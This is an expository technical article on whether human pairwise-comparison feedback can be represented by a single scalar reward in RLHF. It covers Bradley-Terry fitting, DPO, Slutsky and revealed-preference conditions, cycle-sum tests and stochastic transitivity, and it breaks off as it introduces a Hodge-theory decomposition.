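# Utility consistency and other structural constraints on reward models learned from human feedback

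## How a reward model is fitted to human comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores responses to a prompt, where the score is meant to measure how good people find the response. Developers use reward models to train AI systems on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as writing a poem, a summary or a tactful reply. People compare pairs of responses, a neural network learns to score the preferred response in each pair higher, and the AI system is then trained to produce responses with high scores. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

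Like a utility in economics, the score puts every option on a single scale, and the system then optimizes for the highest score. Not all comparisons fit on such a scale. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer is clear, but no set of numbers can reproduce all three. Researchers who study utility consistency ask which conditions comparisons must meet before a single scale can represent them, how closely real feedback meets those conditions, and what developers should do when it falls short. Nearly all of this research starts from one standard method of fitting the scores.

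### The feedback pipeline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the modern pattern for fitting reward models to human comparisons, using simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers left out the pairs that the contractor could not compare, so the data contained no record of those cases.

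OpenAI applied the method to instruction-following in language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, supplied the human data for InstructGPT. The language model GPT-3 first learned to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked sampled outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm used about 31,000 prompts without any human labels to adjust the policy (the AI system being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt) to raise the reward model's score for its responses. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times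 larger. Ouyang and colleagues note that these preferences are mostly those of their own labelers and researchers, and they do not claim to represent human values at large.

The ranking step hides any contradictions a labeler would have made when judging pairs one at a time. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs, and these cannot form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) because they all come from a single ordering.

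The last stage does not maximise the score alone. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ produces, $r$ the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before this stage of training. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

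### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

To learn scores from choices, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

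If $p$ is the probability that the first response wins, its log-odds of winning are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that these log-odds equal the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, each response wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward wins about 73% of the time, rising to about 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

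A reward model is usually a language model with an added linear layer. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, explains that this layer turns the language model's internal vector for the finished text into one number, called a scalar reward. The reward model scores each response separately, so any two responses can be compared by subtracting their scores.

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so as to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the cross-entropy loss is

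$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the order is wrong.

One pair is enough to see the fit at work. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first. Write $d$ for the difference in reward. The average loss is

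$$-0.73\,\ln\sigma(d)-0.27\,\ln\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

and its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-0.73$. The slope vanishes where the predicted probability equals the observed share, which puts the best difference at $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 0.99$, or about 1. The loss there is 0.58. With no difference at all it would be 0.69, and with a difference of 3 it would be 0.86, so an overconfident score costs more than a score that takes no side.

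A figure of 73% is realistic for how often two labelers agree, but the share who side with the majority is higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses split labelers the same way, 73% agreement would correspond to a majority of about 84% and a reward difference of about 1.65.

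Developers almost never have 100 votes on one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of rival language models. The Arena data it cites covers 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, which is ample for rating each model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response is compared with only one other, once. A single vote on its own has no finite best fit, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens. The rest of the data restrains the gap, because the reward is a function of the response's embedding (the vector a neural network computes for it), so a change that widens one gap also shifts the scores of similar responses. The "73%" that a reward model gives for a pair is therefore an estimate pooled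 from similar pairs. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, the data contain no closed loop of comparisons that could reveal a contradiction.

### What the numbers leave open

Add 5 to the reward of every response to some prompt and nothing changes. In the formula the constant cancels:

$$\sigma\big((r_1+c)-(r_2+c)\big)=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the loss. It also leaves the trained policy unchanged, since the expected reward on that prompt rises by $c$ whatever the policy writes. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better. Christiano and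 colleagues accordingly normalised their rewards to a mean of zero. Comparisons across prompts would fix the prompts' reward levels relative to one another, and Sun and colleagues argue for collecting some, but the usual practice is to compare responses to the same prompt.

Comparisons constrain the size of the gaps between rewards, since doubling every reward would raise a predicted 73% chance of choosing one option to 88%. But the size inferred depends on an assumption about how noisy people are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes even when one option is far better. Under that assumption, 73 votes out of 100 imply a reward difference of 1.13 instead of 0.99. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a related extension that multiplies all utilities by a coefficient for the annotator's precision. Choices alone cannot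 separate that coefficient from the utilities, so estimating it takes a calibration task with a known true reward.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced at Stanford, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It rests on a known solution to the penalised objective above. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

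$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is exactly the sort of constant that drops out of a Bradley-Terry comparison. Substituting into the earlier loss leaves

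$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

which contains only the policy and its starting point. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the older pipeline on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with much less machinery.

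DPO doesn't train a separate reward network, but it still assumes that a single scalar reward explains the comparisons. The scaled log-ratio of the policy to its starting point serves as that reward, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this form can express every set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Comparisons that fit no single scale are therefore as much of a problem for DPO as for an explicit reward model, and DPO produces no intermediate scores to inspect.

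The formula for the best policy also shows how strongly the optimisation depends on the scores. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better response over the worse one by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000. That difference corresponds to a 73 to 27 split among annotators, which becomes a nearly deterministic preference at the optimum. This holds for both methods, since they share the objective.

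### Where the model came from

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way of rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a closely related model, in which each option produces a sensation that varies from occasion to occasion, and a person picks whichever option feels stronger at the time. Thurstone's model uses normally distributed variation. Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, gives the Bradley-Terry model.

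Sun and colleagues apply the same idea to annotators. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator then picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, drawing an annotator at random yields the Bradley-Terry probability. Economists call this a random utility model, in which each choice maximises a randomly drawn utility. On this reading, 73% is a share of people. The same mathematics can also describe one person whose choices vary, and votes on a single pair are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Either way, the derivation assumes the fixed true utility.

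In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula without a model of noise. His choice axiom requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on which other options are available. Anyone who satisfies it chooses as though each option had a fixed positive weight and a probability of being chosen proportional to that weight. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

Machine learning researchers adopted the Bradley-Terry model mostly for convenience. Kaufmann and colleagues first cite its closed-form formula, which makes it easy to compute the gradient needed to train a neural network. They also cite Luce's axiom as an attraction. Thurstone's normal curve would have served about as well. Under it, a 73% win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.61. If A beats B and B beats C at that rate, Thurstone's model predicts that A will beat C 89% of the time, compared with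 88% under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues say the two fits are usually very similar. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "what worked in early RLHF and has stuck".

### Prediction or form

The calculation about A, B and C shows that once a scalar reward model has fitted two of the comparisons, the third is determined. This constraint has historically been defended both as a good summary of how people choose and as a property that any utility ought to have. Hamilton and colleagues sort the arguments for Bradley-Terry into groups, one based on axioms that a model of comparisons ought to satisfy and the others on statistical or game-like derivations. They quote a 1983 claim that the axiomatic approach yields the "one and only one correct way" to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, and remark that this "seems a little bold".

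In RLHF the two defences are often not clearly separated. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, observe that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which derives a utility function from a few axioms about preferences, in theory justifies building a scalar reward. In practice, developers use a looser standard, under which a reward model is good if the system trained on it turns out well. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry loss. They compared the two in more than 12,000 training runs. Their argument works well when a developer samples several responses and keeps the best, but it is weaker for the penalised objective, where the size of the difference in reward determines how far the policy moves. Their alternative drops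 the logistic curve but still gives each response a single utility.

A model of that form ranks responses consistently even if the annotators were inconsistent, and the policy trained on it may still choose inconsistently. The model can be defended because it predicts people's choices or because it has the form a utility must have. If people's comparisons came from one utility, this distinction would hardly matter, because with enough data the best predictor of their choices would also have that form. To the extent that they do not, a developer must choose between a model that predicts people better and one that is fit to be maximised. For which of these reasons do developers choose such a model, and how far do the two agree on real feedback?

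## Which conditions preferences must meet to come from a utility

Measuring how closely feedback fits a single utility requires knowing what conditions a single utility places on preferences. Economists worked these out for shoppers long before reward models existed. Given prices, a shopper's income and the goods the shopper buys, they asked whether some utility function could explain all the purchases. If one could, the purchases are integrable, meaning that the local pieces of preference information add up to one utility function without contradiction. The same idea applies to votes between responses, where it can be checked using only addition.

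### The Slutsky conditions

A smooth demand function is consistent with utility maximisation if and only if its Slutsky matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite. This is how *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry* (Gunsilius and Sithole, 2026) summarises the theorem that Hurwicz and Uzawa published in 1971, the version economists now cite. The original theorem also assumed some regularity conditions, and *Non-Smooth Integrability Theory* (Hosoya, 2022) removes one of them, a limit on how sharply demand responds to income. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) traces the problem to a monograph that Antonelli published in 1886. Pareto took it up in 1906. After the mathematician Volterra criticised his treatment in a review, Pareto used the French edition of his book to try to build a theory of the consumer without the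 integrability condition. Samuelson returned to the question in 1950.

Write $q_i(p,y)$ for the amount of good $i$ that a consumer buys at prices $p$ and income $y$. The entries of the Slutsky matrix are

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j}+q_j\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial y}$$

The first term is the change in purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises. The rise also makes the consumer poorer, by $q_j$ per unit of price increase, and the second term adds back the purchases that the lost income would have paid for. So $S_{ij}$ measures how the price of $j$ affects purchases of $i$ when the consumer is compensated for the lost buying power. The matrix usually leaves out one good, which serves as money.

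Symmetry means that $S_{ij}=S_{ji}$. If a compensated rise in the price of coffee adds one cup of tea to the shopping, the same rise in the price of tea must add one cup of coffee. It is not obvious why a sensible person should obey this rule, but an example shows what happens to someone who does not. Suppose a consumer's demand is

$$q_{\text{tea}}=10-2p_{\text{tea}}+p_{\text{coffee}},\qquad q_{\text{coffee}}=10-2p_{\text{coffee}}$$

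and any income left over stays in the consumer's pocket. Coffee's price affects tea purchases, but tea's price does not affect coffee purchases, so the two off-diagonal entries are 1 and 0.

Suppose a trader moves the prices in tiny steps, and at each step settles up with the consumer for the change in the cost of what the consumer is buying. Each step leaves the consumer as well off as before, in the consumer's own judgment. The trader raises the price of tea from 1 to 2 and pays out 8 in total, then raises the price of coffee from 1 to 2 and pays out 7. Next the trader lowers tea back to 1 and collects 9, because the consumer buys more tea when coffee is more expensive. Lowering coffee back to 1 brings in another 7. The prices and the purchases of tea and coffee are now back where they started, but the consumer is 1 unit of money poorer, and the trader can repeat the loop. If the matrix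 were symmetric, the payments around any such loop would cancel.

Samuelson called a consumer of this kind "easily cheated". In his version, the consumer swaps one bundle of goods for a second that seems just as good, the second for a third, and the third for a smaller amount of the first. Hosoya proves that symmetry rules out exactly these loops, in which every step looks like an improvement but the path returns to its starting point.

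Negative semidefiniteness means that $v^{\top}Sv\le 0$ for every vector of price changes $v$. A compensated consumer therefore never shifts purchases, on balance, towards goods that have become more expensive. When only the price of good $i$ changes, the condition reduces to $S_{ii}\le 0$. Without compensation, a consumer may still buy more of a good after its price rises, because the rise makes them poorer and a poorer person can need more of a cheap staple.

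One of Hosoya's examples satisfies symmetry but not negative semidefiniteness. A consumer values each of two goods in proportion to the amount they already hold, so with 2 units of bread and 1 of cheese they would like more bread. Their valuations come from a utility, half the sum of the squared amounts, so no series of trades that they see as improvements can return them to their starting bundle. But if both prices are 1 and income is 2, the only bundle at which they see no reason to trade is one unit of each, which has the lowest utility on the budget line. Symmetry therefore ensures that a utility exists, but negative semidefiniteness is needed to ensure that the bundle where the consumer stops trading maximises it. Hosoya also shows that if someone doesn't know their own utility and can only tell which small trades are improvements, they are sure to settle on the right bundle, whatever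 improvements they pick, only if both properties hold.

Symmetry is more demanding than negative semidefiniteness. With two goods it holds automatically, since the matrix without the money good is a single number. With $n$ goods it imposes $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ separate equations, or 1 for three goods and 36 for ten. Hosoya proves that among all possible consumers of three or more goods, those who satisfy symmetry form a nowhere dense set, so arbitrarily small changes in a person's valuations can break it. Negative semidefiniteness can survive small changes because it is an inequality. Hosoya concludes that anyone who models a person as a utility maximiser should know how much they are assuming, not that economists should drop symmetry.

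### Testing a finite list of purchases

The Slutsky matrix consists of derivatives of the demand function, and nobody observes a whole demand function. In 1967 Afriat published a test that needs only a finite list of purchases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) states the test in full and uses it to decide whether a radar behaves as if it were maximising a utility.

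If a shopper bought one basket when another cost no more, the first must have at least as much utility as the second. If the second cost strictly less, the first must have strictly more utility, because otherwise the shopper could have done better by buying the second and spending the change on something extra. A set of purchases satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict one returns to its starting basket.

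Two purchases are enough to violate it. The consumer who wants more of whatever they already have could shop like this:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bread, 2 cheese | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 bread, 1 cheese | 5 | 4 |

In week 1 the shopper paid 5 when the other basket cost 4, so the week 1 basket must have the higher utility. By the same reasoning, the shopper's choice in week 2 means that the week 2 basket must have the higher utility. No utility function that rises with the amounts can explain both choices.

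Afriat's theorem states that GARP is all one has to check. A utility function explains the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP, which in turn holds exactly when one can find a utility level $\phi_k$ and a positive number $\lambda_k$ for each purchase $k$ such that

$$\phi_s\le \phi_k+\lambda_k\,p_k\cdot(x_s-x_k)\quad\text{for all } k,s$$

where $p_k$ are the prices and $x_k$ is the basket. The number $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little more money at the time of purchase $k$. For the two weeks above, the inequalities are $\phi_2\le\phi_1-\lambda_1$ and $\phi_1\le\phi_2-\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le-\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, which is impossible when both numbers are positive.

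Swap the two baskets and the contradiction disappears. The shopper now spends 4 each week, and the other basket would have cost 5. Setting both utility levels to 0 and both $\lambda$s to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the theorem then supplies a utility function that explains the purchases:

$$U(\text{bread},\text{cheese})=\min\{\text{bread}+2\,\text{cheese}-4,\;\; 2\,\text{bread}+\text{cheese}-4\}$$

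The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) builds the utility this way for any list that passes, as the lowest of several planes. Such a function is always continuous, increasing and concave (each extra unit adds no more than the one before), so a list of purchases that fits any sensible utility also fits a concave one. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) calls this the theorem's best-known implication: on finite data, assuming a concave utility rules out no more than the much weaker assumption that the shopper always wants a little more of something.

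Checking GARP takes little computation: Krishnamurthy gives a running time that grows with the cube of the number of purchases. GARP can serve as a constraint during training as well as a test. It establishes only an ordering, because any increasing transformation of $U$ explains the purchases equally well, so the distance between two utilities has no meaning under GARP.

### Zero cycle sums

Annotators have no budgets and choose between only two options at a time, but many votes on the same pair show what percentage favor each option. The Bradley-Terry model uses the size of these percentages as well as which option gets more votes, so preferences must meet a stricter condition to fit the model than to fit an ordering.

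Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that A beats B, so that $\ell_{BA}=-\ell_{AB}$. The cycle sum of a closed loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A, is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, in this case $\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that if the comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt and no win rate is 0 or 100%, a Bradley-Terry reward exists exactly when every cycle sum is zero.

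One half of the proof is immediate. If rewards exist, the cycle sum is

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

and the same cancellation works for a loop of any length.

For the other half, suppose every cycle sum is zero. Give one response, C, a reward of 0. For any other response X, follow a path of comparisons from X to C and let $r_X$ be the sum of the log-odds along it. Every path gives the same sum, because going out along one path and back along another makes a closed loop, whose sum is zero. If annotators have compared X and Y, one path from X to C goes through Y first, so $r_X=\ell_{XY}+r_Y$. This gives $\ell_{XY}=r_X-r_Y$, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. The only free choice was the reward of C, so the rewards are unique up to an additive constant.

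This is the tea and coffee argument again, with log-odds in place of payments. In both cases, a quantity that depends only on the current option must return to its starting value after a closed loop of comparisons. The number of conditions is also the same. If annotators compare every pair among $n$ responses, there are $n(n-1)/2$ log-odds but only $n-1$ free differences in reward, so the data must satisfy $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ equations. That means no equations for two responses, one for three, and 36 for ten. When every pair has votes, checking the triangles is enough, because longer loops break up into triangles. When the comparisons contain no closed loop, as in the typical reward-modelling dataset, there are no equations to satisfy, so a reward always exists.

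### Conditions weaker than a zero cycle sum

Feedback that fails the cycle-sum condition can still satisfy weaker conditions that psychologists and statisticians have defined. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The last column gives win rates for A over B, B over C and A over C. In every row but the last, these rates satisfy that row's condition and violate the one in the next row.

| Condition | What it requires | A–B, B–C, A–C |
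|---|---|---|
| No majority cycle | No loop in which each response beats the next more than half the time | 50%, 50%, 40% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time | 80%, 80%, 60% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | In the same case, A beats C at least as often as the lower of the other two rates | 90%, 60%, 70% |
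| Strong stochastic transitivity | In the same case, A beats C at least as often as the higher of the other two rates | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Difference model | Each response has a reward, and some strictly increasing function turns reward differences into win rates | 73%, 73%, 89% |
| Zero cycle sums | That function is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model | 60%, 60%, 69% |

The absence of majority cycles differs from weak stochastic transitivity only when some pair is exactly tied. Weak stochastic transitivity is enough for a utility that ranks the responses but doesn't specify how often each one wins. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) explains that the condition holds exactly when each response can be given a number such that, in any pair, the response with the higher number wins at least half the time.

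*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites Tversky and Russo's proof that strong stochastic transitivity is equivalent to independence between alternatives. This means that if people choose A over C at least as often as they choose B over C, they must also choose A over any other option at least as often as they choose B over that option. The paper also cites a review that found many violations of strong stochastic transitivity in human choices but little evidence against the weak form.

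A difference model gives each response a reward and uses a link function, a rising curve, to turn the difference between two rewards into a probability. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) treats the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models as two choices of link. The 73%, 73%, 89% row comes from Thurstone's normal curve, and its cycle sum is about −0.10. Those votes fit a single reward through the normal curve, but not through the logistic curve. A small nonzero cycle sum can therefore mean that the developer assumed the wrong link, not that people's preferences conflict.

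### A consistent ranking that no reward difference explains

The win rates of 60% for all three pairs look harmless. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, so the ranking is plain, and the rates satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. (Some papers, including *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), define the strong condition with a strict inequality, and by that definition the table fails it.)

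| Pair | Observed win rate | Log-odds | Rate that Bradley-Terry needs, given the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| B over C | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.41 | 69% |

If A is 0.41 above B, and B is 0.41 above C, then A must be 0.81 above C, a win rate of 69%. The observed gap between A and C is only 0.41, so the cycle sum is $0.41+0.41-0.41=0.41$ instead of zero, and no Bradley-Terry reward fits.

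No other strictly increasing link function can fit these win rates either. Under any such link, the better of two items must beat every third item more often, a property given in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). Here A beats B and C equally often, so B and C would need to have the same reward. B would then beat C half the time, but it wins 60% of the time.

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) requires only that the link function never decrease. This weaker requirement allows a step function that returns 60% for every positive reward difference, which fits the table. With such a link, however, reward differences of 0.1 and 10 predict the same votes, so only the ranking of the rewards is usable, not their sizes.

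Votes like these can come from people who agree completely about what each response is worth. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair equal the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus a term for habits such as favouring whichever response comes first. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.41 and 0, and annotators have no such habits. If they give the comparison of A with C half the attention they give the other two, its log-odds fall from 0.81 to 0.41, which produces the 60% table. If they reduced their attention equally for every pair, the preferences would still fit a utility, with all the rewards shrunk by the same factor.

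### Consistent people and an inconsistent majority

A majority cycle violates every condition in the ladder. Three equal-sized groups of annotators can produce one even when each group holds a consistent ranking, so a cycle doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were confused.

| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| One third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
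| One third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each of the three log-odds around the loop is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so the cycle sum is 2.08, about five times the sum for the 60% table.

Drawing an annotator at random from these groups gives a random utility model. Such models don't have a rung on the ladder, because they restrict the votes in a different way. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* gives the exact test for up to five options. For every three options,

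$$1\le P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)+P(C\succ A)\le 2$$

The upper limit holds because any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the average over a population cannot exceed two. The same argument applied to the three reversed statements gives the lower limit. The two-thirds table sums to exactly 2, the most cyclic result that consistent people can produce. At 70% for each pair, the sum would be 2.1, which is possible only if some annotators contradict themselves.

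Song and colleagues point out that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the random utility test implies the other. The two-thirds table passes the test but fails weak stochastic transitivity. Win rates of 90% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 60% for A over C satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and give a clear ranking, but they fail the test. Their sum is $0.9+0.9+0.4=2.2$, which exceeds 2, so no population of consistent rankers could have produced these rates. Moderate stochastic transitivity, or any stronger form, guarantees the inequality.

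The Bradley-Terry model is a random utility model, but it cannot produce a cycle because the random disturbances in its derivation are independent and identically distributed. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* proves that every random utility model with such disturbances satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Independent disturbances cannot reproduce the pattern in the three groups above, where the utilities of A, B and C vary together. For example, someone who puts B first also puts A last.

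Vote shares alone rarely settle which explanation is right. The two-thirds table could also come from identical annotators who each favour A over B, B over C and C over A with probability two thirds. To tell the cases apart, a developer would need the same people to judge all three pairs. Economists face the same problem when they have only one purchase per household. *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* (Kono, 2025) proves that the average Slutsky matrix cannot be used to test symmetry when the data show the spread of purchases at each price and income, but not how any one household's purchases change as these change. Gunsilius and Sithole have since found a restriction that the same kind of data must satisfy if households satisfy symmetry. It applies to the quantiles of demand for one good given demand for another, so these more detailed statistics can reveal a violation that the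 average hides.

### What a scalar reward has to discard

A scalar reward model is integrable by construction. Its reward differences sum to zero around every loop, even if the annotators' preferences contain cycles. A developer can therefore find cycles in the feedback only by checking the votes, because the reward model never has any.

A developer who imposes integrability therefore chooses which part of the votes to discard. For the 60% table, they could keep the win rates of A over B and B over C and overstate A over C at 69%, keep A over C at 60% and understate the other two at 55%, or spread the error over all three pairs. The ranking is the same in each case, but the trained policy changes. With the penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of giving A over C rise about 3,300-fold under the first option, where the reward gap is 0.81, and about 58-fold under the second, where it is 0.41.

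With the two-thirds table, the developer cannot preserve the direction of every majority. Equal rewards predict a 50% split on every pair, even though each pair had a clear majority. Scores that rank A above B above C match the first group's preferences completely but go against the two thirds of annotators who prefer C to A. Discarding the cycle sum removes a measurement error if the sum comes from uneven attention, but if it comes from groups who want different things, discarding it overrules some of them, and no one can tell from the scores that this happened.

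### Passing a test without a utility behind it

A failed test shows that no single reward explains the votes, but passing doesn't establish that the fitted reward is correct. Xing gives a case where the votes fit a Bradley-Terry reward exactly and the reward is still wrong. Suppose annotators favor familiar formats, which adds a fixed bonus $b_i$ to response $i$. Differences in bonus cancel around every loop, as differences in true reward do, so all cycle sums are zero. The fitted reward is then the attention-scaled true reward plus the bonus. If the bonus favors the worse response by more than the scaled true reward favors the better one, the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round.

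For the Slutsky conditions, Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, goes further and derives them without assuming a rational consumer. His consumer can process only a limited amount of information, and so buys at random, choosing a bundle $x$ with probability

$$q(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta\,[U(x)-\lambda\, p\cdot x]}$$

where $p_0$ describes the consumer's habits, $U$ is the value of a bundle, $\lambda$ is the value of money and $\beta$ grows with the capacity to process information. Bhandari then works out how the average purchase responds to prices, and gets the substitution matrix

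$$S=-\beta\lambda\,\Sigma$$

in which $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the consumer's own purchases. Every covariance matrix is symmetric and positive semidefinite, so $S$ is symmetric and negative semidefinite at any capacity, provided that the budget binds and $\lambda$ is positive. The argument uses the exponential form of the choice rule and assumes almost nothing about $U$.

Individual purchases by the same consumer can violate GARP because they are random. Over repeated trips, there is always some chance that the consumer picks one basket over another and later does the opposite, in a pattern that no utility allows. An economist who saw only the averages would still find both signs of a utility maximiser. In Bhandari's worked example, a sixteenfold fall in $\beta$ makes purchases of the first good four times as spread out but leaves the matrix unchanged. That example has only two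 goods, where symmetry is a weak test, so the result rests on the general derivation.

Bhandari shows that average behaviour can satisfy the Slutsky conditions when individual choices contradict one another, and when $U$ lacks the shape that the classical theory assumes. He also concludes that compensated demand slopes downward even if the consumer's preferences are intransitive and no utility represents them. That conclusion is too strong, because the model still assigns each bundle a fixed number $U(x)$, and a ranking by fixed numbers is always transitive.

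Bhandari's choice rule has the same form as the best policy under the penalised objective of RLHF, except that his $\beta$ multiplies the value and the penalty $\beta$ in RLHF divides it. He also extends the model to machines that run a policy of limited capacity. A trained system's average choices could therefore pass a test of this kind because of the exponential form alone, so one has to examine its choices individually to find out whether they are consistent.

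## Testing whether feedback data fit any single reward

A Bradley-Terry reward exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, but a finite number of votes almost never gives exactly zero. If annotators' choices follow one reward and 100 people vote on each of three closely matched pairs, each win rate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the sum around the loop will typically miss zero by about 0.35. A test therefore has to measure how far the votes depart from a single reward and compare that distance with what chance would produce.

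### Splitting the votes into a scalar part and a cyclic component

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a way to measure how far data are from fitting any single reward. They had film ratings and similar data in mind, but it works for any set of pairwise comparisons.

One starts by drawing a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that people have compared. Each line carries the log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ that item $i$ beats item $j$, and a weight $w_{ij}$, usually the number of votes. The next step is to find the scores $s$ that come closest to reproducing all the log-odds at once:

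$$\min_{s}\;\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2$$

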